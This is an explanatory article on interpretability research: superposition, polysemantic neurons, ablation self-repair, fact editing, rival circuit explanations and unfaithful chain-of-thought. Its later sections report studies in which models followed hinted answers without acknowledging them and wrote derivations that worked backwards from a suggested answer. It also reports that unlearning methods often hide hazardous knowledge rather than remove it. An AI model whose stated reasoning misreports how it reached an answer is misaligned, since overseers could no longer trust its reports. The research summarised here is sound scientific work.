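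An applicant who receives only an explanation can't run a deletion test, scramble the parameters or retrain the model, because these tests require access to the model or its data. Some regulators can get that access. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to explain the systems it supervises and open them to inspection.

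## How one set of parameters comes to carry many functions

Large neural networks are much harder to inspect than the savings models and fire alarms, partly because of entanglement. The term can mean any of three things:

- One neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.
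- One parameter serves several functions, so changing it for the sake of one also affects the others.
- A network's knowledge, reasoning and style depend on one another, so developers can't change one and leave the rest as they were.

A network can be entangled in one of these ways but not another. Suppose f₁ is 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and f₂ is 1 when the text mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. A layer has two neurons, a = f₁ + f₂ and b = f₁ − f₂, so both neurons respond to both features. The network outputs ua + vb, where u and v are parameters. This equals (u + v)f₁ + (u − v)f₂, so raising u alone changes the effect of both features on the output, but raising u and v by the same amount changes only the effect of French. A developer who knew this arrangement could therefore change one function without changing the other, even though every neuron and parameter is involved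 in both.

Even a neuron that is easy to describe can serve several functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's language models, that pushes the output towards the word "John". It does this both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, so any change to its output weights would alter its contribution to both facts.

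### Two features in one number

The leading theory of why neurons become polysemantic is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small "toy" networks in 2022. A network is in superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, with one dimension per activation. In the toy networks, each feature has a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of another.

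In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which the layer has a single activation, h = f₁ − f₂. The features f₁ and f₂ are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The next layer reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
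| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right except when both features are present, because the features then cancel out and the next layer reads both as absent. No other way of reading h could avoid this error, because h is also 0 when neither feature is present. But if each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000. The readings then explain 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99%, of each feature's variance, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

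A linear reading, which multiplies h by one constant and adds another, explains at most half of the variance of f₁. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. With p = 0.01, that is 0.51 when only f₁ is present and −0.49 when only f₂ is. Half of the variance of h comes from f₂, and a linear reading can't remove it. ReLU can remove it because the two features push h in opposite directions.

The alternative to sharing is to store f₁ exactly and always read f₂ as absent. The average squared error, summed over both features, is then p, compared with 2p² for sharing. With p = 0.01, sharing makes the error 50 times smaller. Sharing no longer reduces the error once each feature is present at least half the time.

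Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of features f through a narrower layer and restore it, by minimising

‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖².

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of constants. The trained networks gave some features their own dimension, stored others in shared dimensions and dropped the rest. Which features shared dimensions depended on how rare and important they were. The directions of these features often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

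In the triangle, three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. If only one feature is present, with value 1, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. If all three are equally present, they cancel out and the layer's values are all zero, just as they are when no feature is present. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 also adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. ReLU doesn't remove positive numbers, so the network has to use the constants in b to subtract about 0.31 from every reading. This also reduces the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

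### How wide a layer must be

A layer's capacity depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads the features back from the activations. Let d be the number of features and k the largest number present at once. Shi and colleagues compare four kinds of decoder, and the table gives their results, omitting constants and some smaller factors.

| Decoder | Width needed | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
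| One fixed linear map | About k² log d | Reads every combination of up to k features to within a set error |
| Linear map followed by a simple rule such as ReLU | No general figure | Depends on the rule and on which features occur together |
| Sparse optimisation | About k log(d/k) | Exact recovery, if the feature directions are suitable |
| Any procedure | Depends on what the activations preserve | Impossible if two combinations give the same activations |

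For each input separately, sparse optimisation searches for a small set of features that would produce the observed activations. If k, the number of features that can be present at once, doubles, sparse optimisation needs a layer about twice as wide, while a fixed linear map needs one about four times as wide. Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that no choice of directions and linear map does much better than this fourfold increase, at least when k grows no faster than log d.

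For both decoders, the required width depends mainly on k, the number of features present at once, and grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. If k stays the same, doubling the width can therefore square the number of features the layer holds.

Researchers often test whether a network represents a feature by fitting a linear map, called a probe, to its activations. In the two-feature layer, a probe would explain only half of a feature's variance, even though the next layer recovers that feature almost perfectly. A poor probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

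The widths in the table are for layers whose directions someone has chosen well. Training might find worse directions, or the trained network might not need to read every combination of features accurately.

### Computing with shared neurons

Layers also compute new features from existing ones, and when these computations share neurons, individual parameters serve several functions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer neurons than features to output the absolute value of each feature. Separate circuits would have needed two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so the trained network shared neurons between features. In one arrangement, a neuron that helped compute one output also raised an unrelated output, and a second neuron pushed the unrelated output back below zero, where ReLU set it to zero. The second neuron's weight on that output makes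 sense only as a correction for the first neuron.

Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that computing features takes more neurons than storing them. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, if only a few are present at once. They then considered a network design that, with the right parameters, could compute any ordered list of n combinations such as "in French and mentions a dog". Specifying such a list takes about n log n bits. A network with a fixed number of layers has only about m² parameters to hold those bits, and each parameter has limited precision, so n can't exceed roughly m²/log m. This limit is far below the number of features the layer could store, but still far above m. They also constructed networks that come close to the limit, so a network can in principle compute many more functions than it has neurons.

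It is less clear whether training finds such arrangements, and Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about one apparent example. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the network's design mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

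Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the unmixed target. When the loss used squared errors, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. Next, they raised each error to the fourth power, which penalizes dropping a feature completely much more heavily. The network now spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the top output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The sharing was therefore real, but it depended on the training objective. Developers train language models with a different objective from either of these, so this experiment doesn't show how much sharing those models contain.

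### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated kinds of input. Superposition is one possible explanation, so finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes the two.

The example of French and dogs shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Both neurons respond to both features, but the direction for French, (1, 1), is at right angles to the direction for dogs, (1, −1). Adding the two activations gives 2f₁, which depends only on the French feature. There is no superposition because the layer has two dimensions for two features. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions don't line up with them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, which must overlap,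 and also require that a single decoder can recover all the features.

A neuron can also come to carry several features by chance during training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found this in layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights sometimes drew several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations could then keep them there.

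Lists of the inputs that activate a neuron most are also weak evidence of what it represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) made such lists for random directions in a language model and found coherent patterns about as often as for neurons. To establish superposition, researchers would have to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

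### How many jobs a neuron has

Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons in language models are easier to understand than results from 2023 suggested. That year, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. In an OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of the neurons examined counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Many researchers then switched to studying the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

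*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, examines neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two signs, called poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

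The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's parameters still serve all of its uses, but if this is right, those uses are related, whereas superposition can put unrelated uses in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

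The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. The OpenAI project used different models, tools and criteria, so comparing the 90% with its 1.7% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

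A high share of poles with one job also doesn't rule out superposition. In the two-feature layer, h is positive when only f₁ is present and negative when only f₂ is, so each pole has one job. The layer would score 100%, although it stores two features in one dimension.

Cammarata's work on image networks tests superposition more directly. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into separate neurons. A shortage of dimensions should instead have led the smaller networks to combine more unrelated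 things in each neuron. This is good evidence that such a shortage didn't make InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret. It doesn't exclude further features stored in combinations of neurons, which researchers could miss by looking at one neuron at a time.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and it became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now argues that no neuron in a later layer recovers the car feature from those dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

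*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, traced what activates each neuron in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. Its predictions of whether a neuron would fire in a passage were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which even a loose description would usually exclude. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated by a model from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from the removal that such a replacement could have undone. The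 second test is better evidence that the descriptions are faithful because it measures their effect on the network's output, but it covers only strong activations.

These results may also depend on the text used to obtain them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. A neuron with one function in ordinary text might have a different one in these cases. This matters because unexpected behaviour is one of the main reasons to look inside a model.

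Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron affects later layers by adding a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's contribution would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers.

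This measurement doesn't count how many unrelated inputs activate a neuron, or how many facts depend on it. The "John" neuron passes because it contributes only one name. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, so a researcher who studied only its inputs would have missed what it contributes.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a task needs. The main task was subject-verb agreement, in which "The parents" should lead to "are" rather than "is". They ranked the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by attribution scores, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activations. Then they set only the top neurons to their averages. These are the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests from ERASER, applied to neurons instead of words.

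About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better for the same number of units. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the layer's combined outputs, which mix the contributions of different neurons. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the necessary set about 100 times smaller.

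The other improvement came from the scoring method. Arora and colleagues replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given input and then takes a single gradient. They used RelP to score the neurons but tested the selected ones in the original network, so the result doesn't depend on the approximation being exact.

The experiment shows that just 200 neurons can carry out a simple grammatical task, but it doesn't rule out that they also help with many other tasks in other texts.

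Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text. They tested a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

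A neuron can be inactive on most inputs and still serve many functions. For example, if a neuron responded to 12 unrelated features, each present in 1% of inputs independently of the others, 89% of inputs would contain none of them. There could also be much larger damage on a few unusual tokens even if the average rise is only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no router and use all of their neurons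 for every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire figure also left out one expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers that share to 12%.

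In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the router accounted for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them, and those tokens may already be similar. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

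Despite its title, the reply is compatible with the claim that most poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token with each neuron doing only one thing. But the counts show that a large model's computation would be too long to read even if every neuron were readable.

### Changing one thing at a time

It can be hard to change one fact in a model without affecting others, even if researchers know what every neuron represents. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could see how the model recalled it. But some of them may also help the model recall other facts, as the "John" neuron does, so removing them all could damage its recall of those facts too.

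Attempts to make models forget dangerous information illustrate the problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a lower test score was poor evidence that the model had lost the facts. Other methods might succeed, and the neuron studies don't test whether developers can change a model's reasoning or style separately.

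Researchers can also try to change one thing by adding a vector to a model's activations, a technique called steering. This would be straightforward if each direction corresponded to one feature, as the toy models of superposition assume. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but together steered the model towards a third, unrelated one. A researcher who has tested a vector at one strength therefore can't assume that applying it more strongly will produce more of the same effect. But because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, the results don't show that the directions a network normally uses have several meanings.

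## Why shared parameters limit explanations made after training

In the triangle from the toy networks, a layer with two activations represents three features along directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged.

The next layer computes the value of the first feature by projecting the activations onto the first direction. The table shows two inputs that produce the same value.

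| Feature values | Activations | Contribution of each feature to the reading | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 2, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the first feature produces the whole reading. In the second, it contributes twice as much, and each of the other two cancels a quarter of that contribution. Values of 3, 2 and 2 would also fit, as would infinitely many others. A researcher who knows all three directions and both activations still can't tell which set of values is right.

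Choosing one requires a further assumption. The usual assumption is sparsity, that few features are present at once, which favours 1, 0, 0. If the features rarely occur together, this choice is right for almost every input. It is wrong for an input whose values are actually 2, 1 and 1, and the error cannot be detected from the activations.

This proves that activations can be ambiguous, but only to someone who looks at that layer alone. Removing the first feature from the input and running the network again distinguishes the two accounts, because the reading falls to 0 on the first and to −1 on the second. This is harder in a real network because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the features are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them.

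The example is the simplest case of a general argument against explaining networks after training:

1. A network's functions share neurons and parameters.
2. Because of this sharing, the activations don't determine how much each function contributed.
3. Removing or editing one part doesn't settle the question, because the rest of the network responds to the change.
4. Several incompatible explanations can therefore pass the accepted tests.
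5. Standard training rewards correct outputs, and nothing in it makes any one of these explanations true.
6. No explanation made after training can therefore be relied on, whatever the method.

Madsen and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they argue that post-hoc attributions are not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not single out one attribution from the alternatives.

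Parameter sharing is well established in toy networks, but researchers dispute its extent in language models. The rest of the argument depends mostly on experiments.

### When other parts compensate

The obvious way to find out what a part of a network does is to remove it. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every possible next token. A part's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's score. Its total effect is how much the score changes when researchers remove the part and let the rest of the network respond.

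In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output for other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

Part of this came from another attention layer that increased its own contribution. The rest came from later layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the most likely token and now lowered it less. Suppose that an attention layer adds 1 to a score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. No other layer has taken over its role, and 0.3 is its correct net effect. But that figure alone doesn't show that the layer had added 1.

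Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, from models in several families and tested them on ordinary text. Later parts of the models compensated for the loss, but incompletely and erratically. For the same head, they might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

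Up to about 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows, even if no later part changes what it does. This growth is a side effect of the experiment, so it isn't evidence that the network has a backup.

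Rushing and Nanda argue that the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, can still partly work despite this problem. A few parts matter far more than the others, so they stand out even if compensation hides some of their effect. Parts of middling importance are more likely to be wrongly included in the circuit or left out of it.

Layers also counteract one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the running total with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Changing the strength of a layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction to match.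 An explanation of one layer's output may therefore describe something that the next layer partly removes.

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons the values they had for other capital cities changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model needed the signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular city. The zeroing result alone would normally count as good evidence that the neurons helped to recall the capital.

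These experiments show that the effect of removing a part can be a poor guide to what the part does, but they don't show that shared neurons are the reason. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as one conjectured cause of compensation. Their own conjecture is that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

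If researchers have correctly located a fact in a model, that location should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact within a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may assign "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

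Next, they used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, to replace the fact with a false one. At the layer where ROME normally works, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

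ROME's edits almost always worked, with an average score of 99% at its usual layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict from the tracing results. Success varied more when the researchers tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, but the tracing results still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

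Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the running total. If so, tracing may correctly show where a model carries a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, although many studies had used such edits to confirm where information was stored.

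### Counting the explanations of a small network

In a large network, researchers can't check every possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check a great many. Their main example has two inputs, two inner layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

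A network can compute XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations for which XOR is 1. An explanation of the network has to identify the method and the neurons that carry out each step. The study tested two common ways of finding such an explanation.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate that fit its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits averaging about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

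The other way is to propose a method and look for neurons whose activations match its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers copy those activations from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the method predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two methods of computing XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network's neurons in 159 different ways.

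The large totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same method and differ only in where they place it in the network. Still, explanations describing two different methods passed the same strict test in one network, so that test can't identify which method the network uses. Anyone can check that both explanations pass, so for this network the result is as good as a proof.

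As the researchers widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the method search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% did in the method search.

Some of these rival explanations would fail a stricter test. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only one of them gives the right output when run by itself, but it wrongly implies that removing that pathway from the full network would change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding tests that remove one component at a time makes the explanation identifiable in this case. The correct explanation is then that the network has both pathways and either is enough.

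Méloux and colleagues also found evidence against this argument when they trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once, with three neurons in each inner layer. The more gates a network had to compute, the fewer explanations they found, at least up to four gates. If sharing caused the multiple explanations, the number should have risen. Spare capacity is a more likely cause, because when a network has more neurons than it needs, more subsets of them can do the computation. That would also explain why wider networks had more explanations. Incompatible explanations can still pass the accepted tests, but in these networks that doesn't follow from sharing.

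### Rival circuits in language models

Yavuz ran a version of this count in three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they had when the model was asked only for the country. This made the model rank "France" above "Paris".

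The group of 12 neurons was small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The full group changed the model's preferred answer on 28 of the 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model had only a weak preference for the correct answer, compared with 4 of the 13 where it had a strong one. However, Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

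A statement like "these 12 neurons produce the answer" is therefore less informative than it seems. But the experiment shows only that an answer can be disturbed in several ways, not that there are several explanations of how the model reached it. Copying in values from an unrelated question also considerably weakened the preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect came from general disruption.

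Two other studies from 2026 compared whole circuits and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, had models continue a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" should lead to "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one set of words also worked on the others, so the differences did not show that the models process rare and common words differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

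As a check, the researchers trained small networks to switch between two rules depending on a cue. The same tests detected the difference between the rules, so they would probably have detected a large one in the language models. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks somewhat arbitrarily among connections that do the same job.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method used to search for a circuit in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale combined published options for the search algorithm, the way to remove a connection, the measure of success and other settings, which gave 15,840 versions of the analysis. Fewer than half produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving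 the circuit's size and the layers it was mainly in.

Two versions chosen at random produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost unrelated, so unlike Makou and colleagues' circuits, they were not interchangeable.

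The studies may disagree because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method and changed the words. Mahale also changed the measure of success, and circuits that do well on different measures are partly answers to different questions, as with attribution methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because the statements still differed in 59% of pairs when the measure was the same. Much of the remaining disagreement was about size. When the circuits were the same size and the statements left size out, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the search found something real, but not reliably enough for two auditors to report the same thing. Mahale tested only one small model on one task.

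Even a circuit that everyone agreed on would usually be incomplete. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### Explanations that a model writes about itself

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its answer. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The same parameters produce the explanation and the answer, so one might expect the explanation to reflect the reasons for the answer better than an outside method could.

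Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own answer doesn't report how the model produced that answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts a likely continuation of the conversation, just as it did when it answered. If it has no access to a record of its parameters and activations, the explanation can't report them. This condition is only partly met within the same conversation, because the attention layers can still access values computed from the earlier activations. Some information about how the model reached its answer is therefore available, but experiments would have to test whether the explanation uses it.

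*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects such experiments. In one from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct one was always under the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option the model had chosen.

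In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in prompts to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models usually adopted the suggestion, although they would often have answered differently without it. Claude acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava have since argued that such tests can overstate how unfaithful explanations are. Both models are also older, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

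Researchers have compared a few explanations with the model's internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it.

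A chain of thought can also be faithful in part. In one type of case Barez and colleagues describe, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step with no written correction. The written steps show roughly how the model approached the problem, even though they don't lead to the answer. Because the model writes a chain of thought before its answer, the text can influence the answer. Researchers can test this by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes, which they can't do with an explanation written afterwards.

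Many researchers rely on chains of thought without such tests. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and 21.7% treated the written reasoning as an account of how the model works and based their methods or safety claims on it. Among the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did so. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but want separate evidence before anyone treats one as an explanation.

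These failures can occur without shared parameters, since a separate program that wrote explanations for another model's answers could go wrong in the same way. The failures are better evidence for the claim about training, because training a model to give correct answers and convincing text does not specifically reward text that accurately describes the computation.

### What open parameters make possible

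Researchers who have a network's parameters can record every activation and make any change they like. McGrath and colleagues contrast this with most research into causes, where scientists don't know the full mechanism and can run only a few experiments. Researchers who study a network can therefore measure how much its later parts compensate when an earlier part is removed. They can remove the part once with the later parts held fixed and once with the later parts free to respond, and report both results.

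Even so, Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". The number of possible experiments is also a problem. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement have more than 10⁶⁰ subsets.

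Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. In the example of the three directions, both accounts predict the same result for every change to the layer's activations and differ only for changes to the features in the input, so someone who will only change the activations doesn't need to choose between them.

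This reply works against Madsen and colleagues because two different explanations can both meet their definition of faithfulness. To show that an explanation fails on agreement, a critic has to find an intervention in the stated family for which the explanation is wrong, not just a rival explanation.

The reply is weaker when people apply an explanation beyond the cases it was tested on, and they often want an explanation for that purpose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the common gaps between what researchers claim and what their evidence supports. In Yavuz's two-step questions, a group of neurons had similar effects when the question was reworded, but much weaker effects on other questions of the same form. Rival explanations that fit all the tested prompts may also predict different results on a new one.

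The reason there are several explanations also matters. If two sets of neurons can each carry out the same step, a true account includes both and the fact that either is enough. This makes the account longer but no harder to understand. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found seem to be interchangeable in this way. The two methods of computing XOR are a more serious problem because they are conflicting accounts of what the network does.

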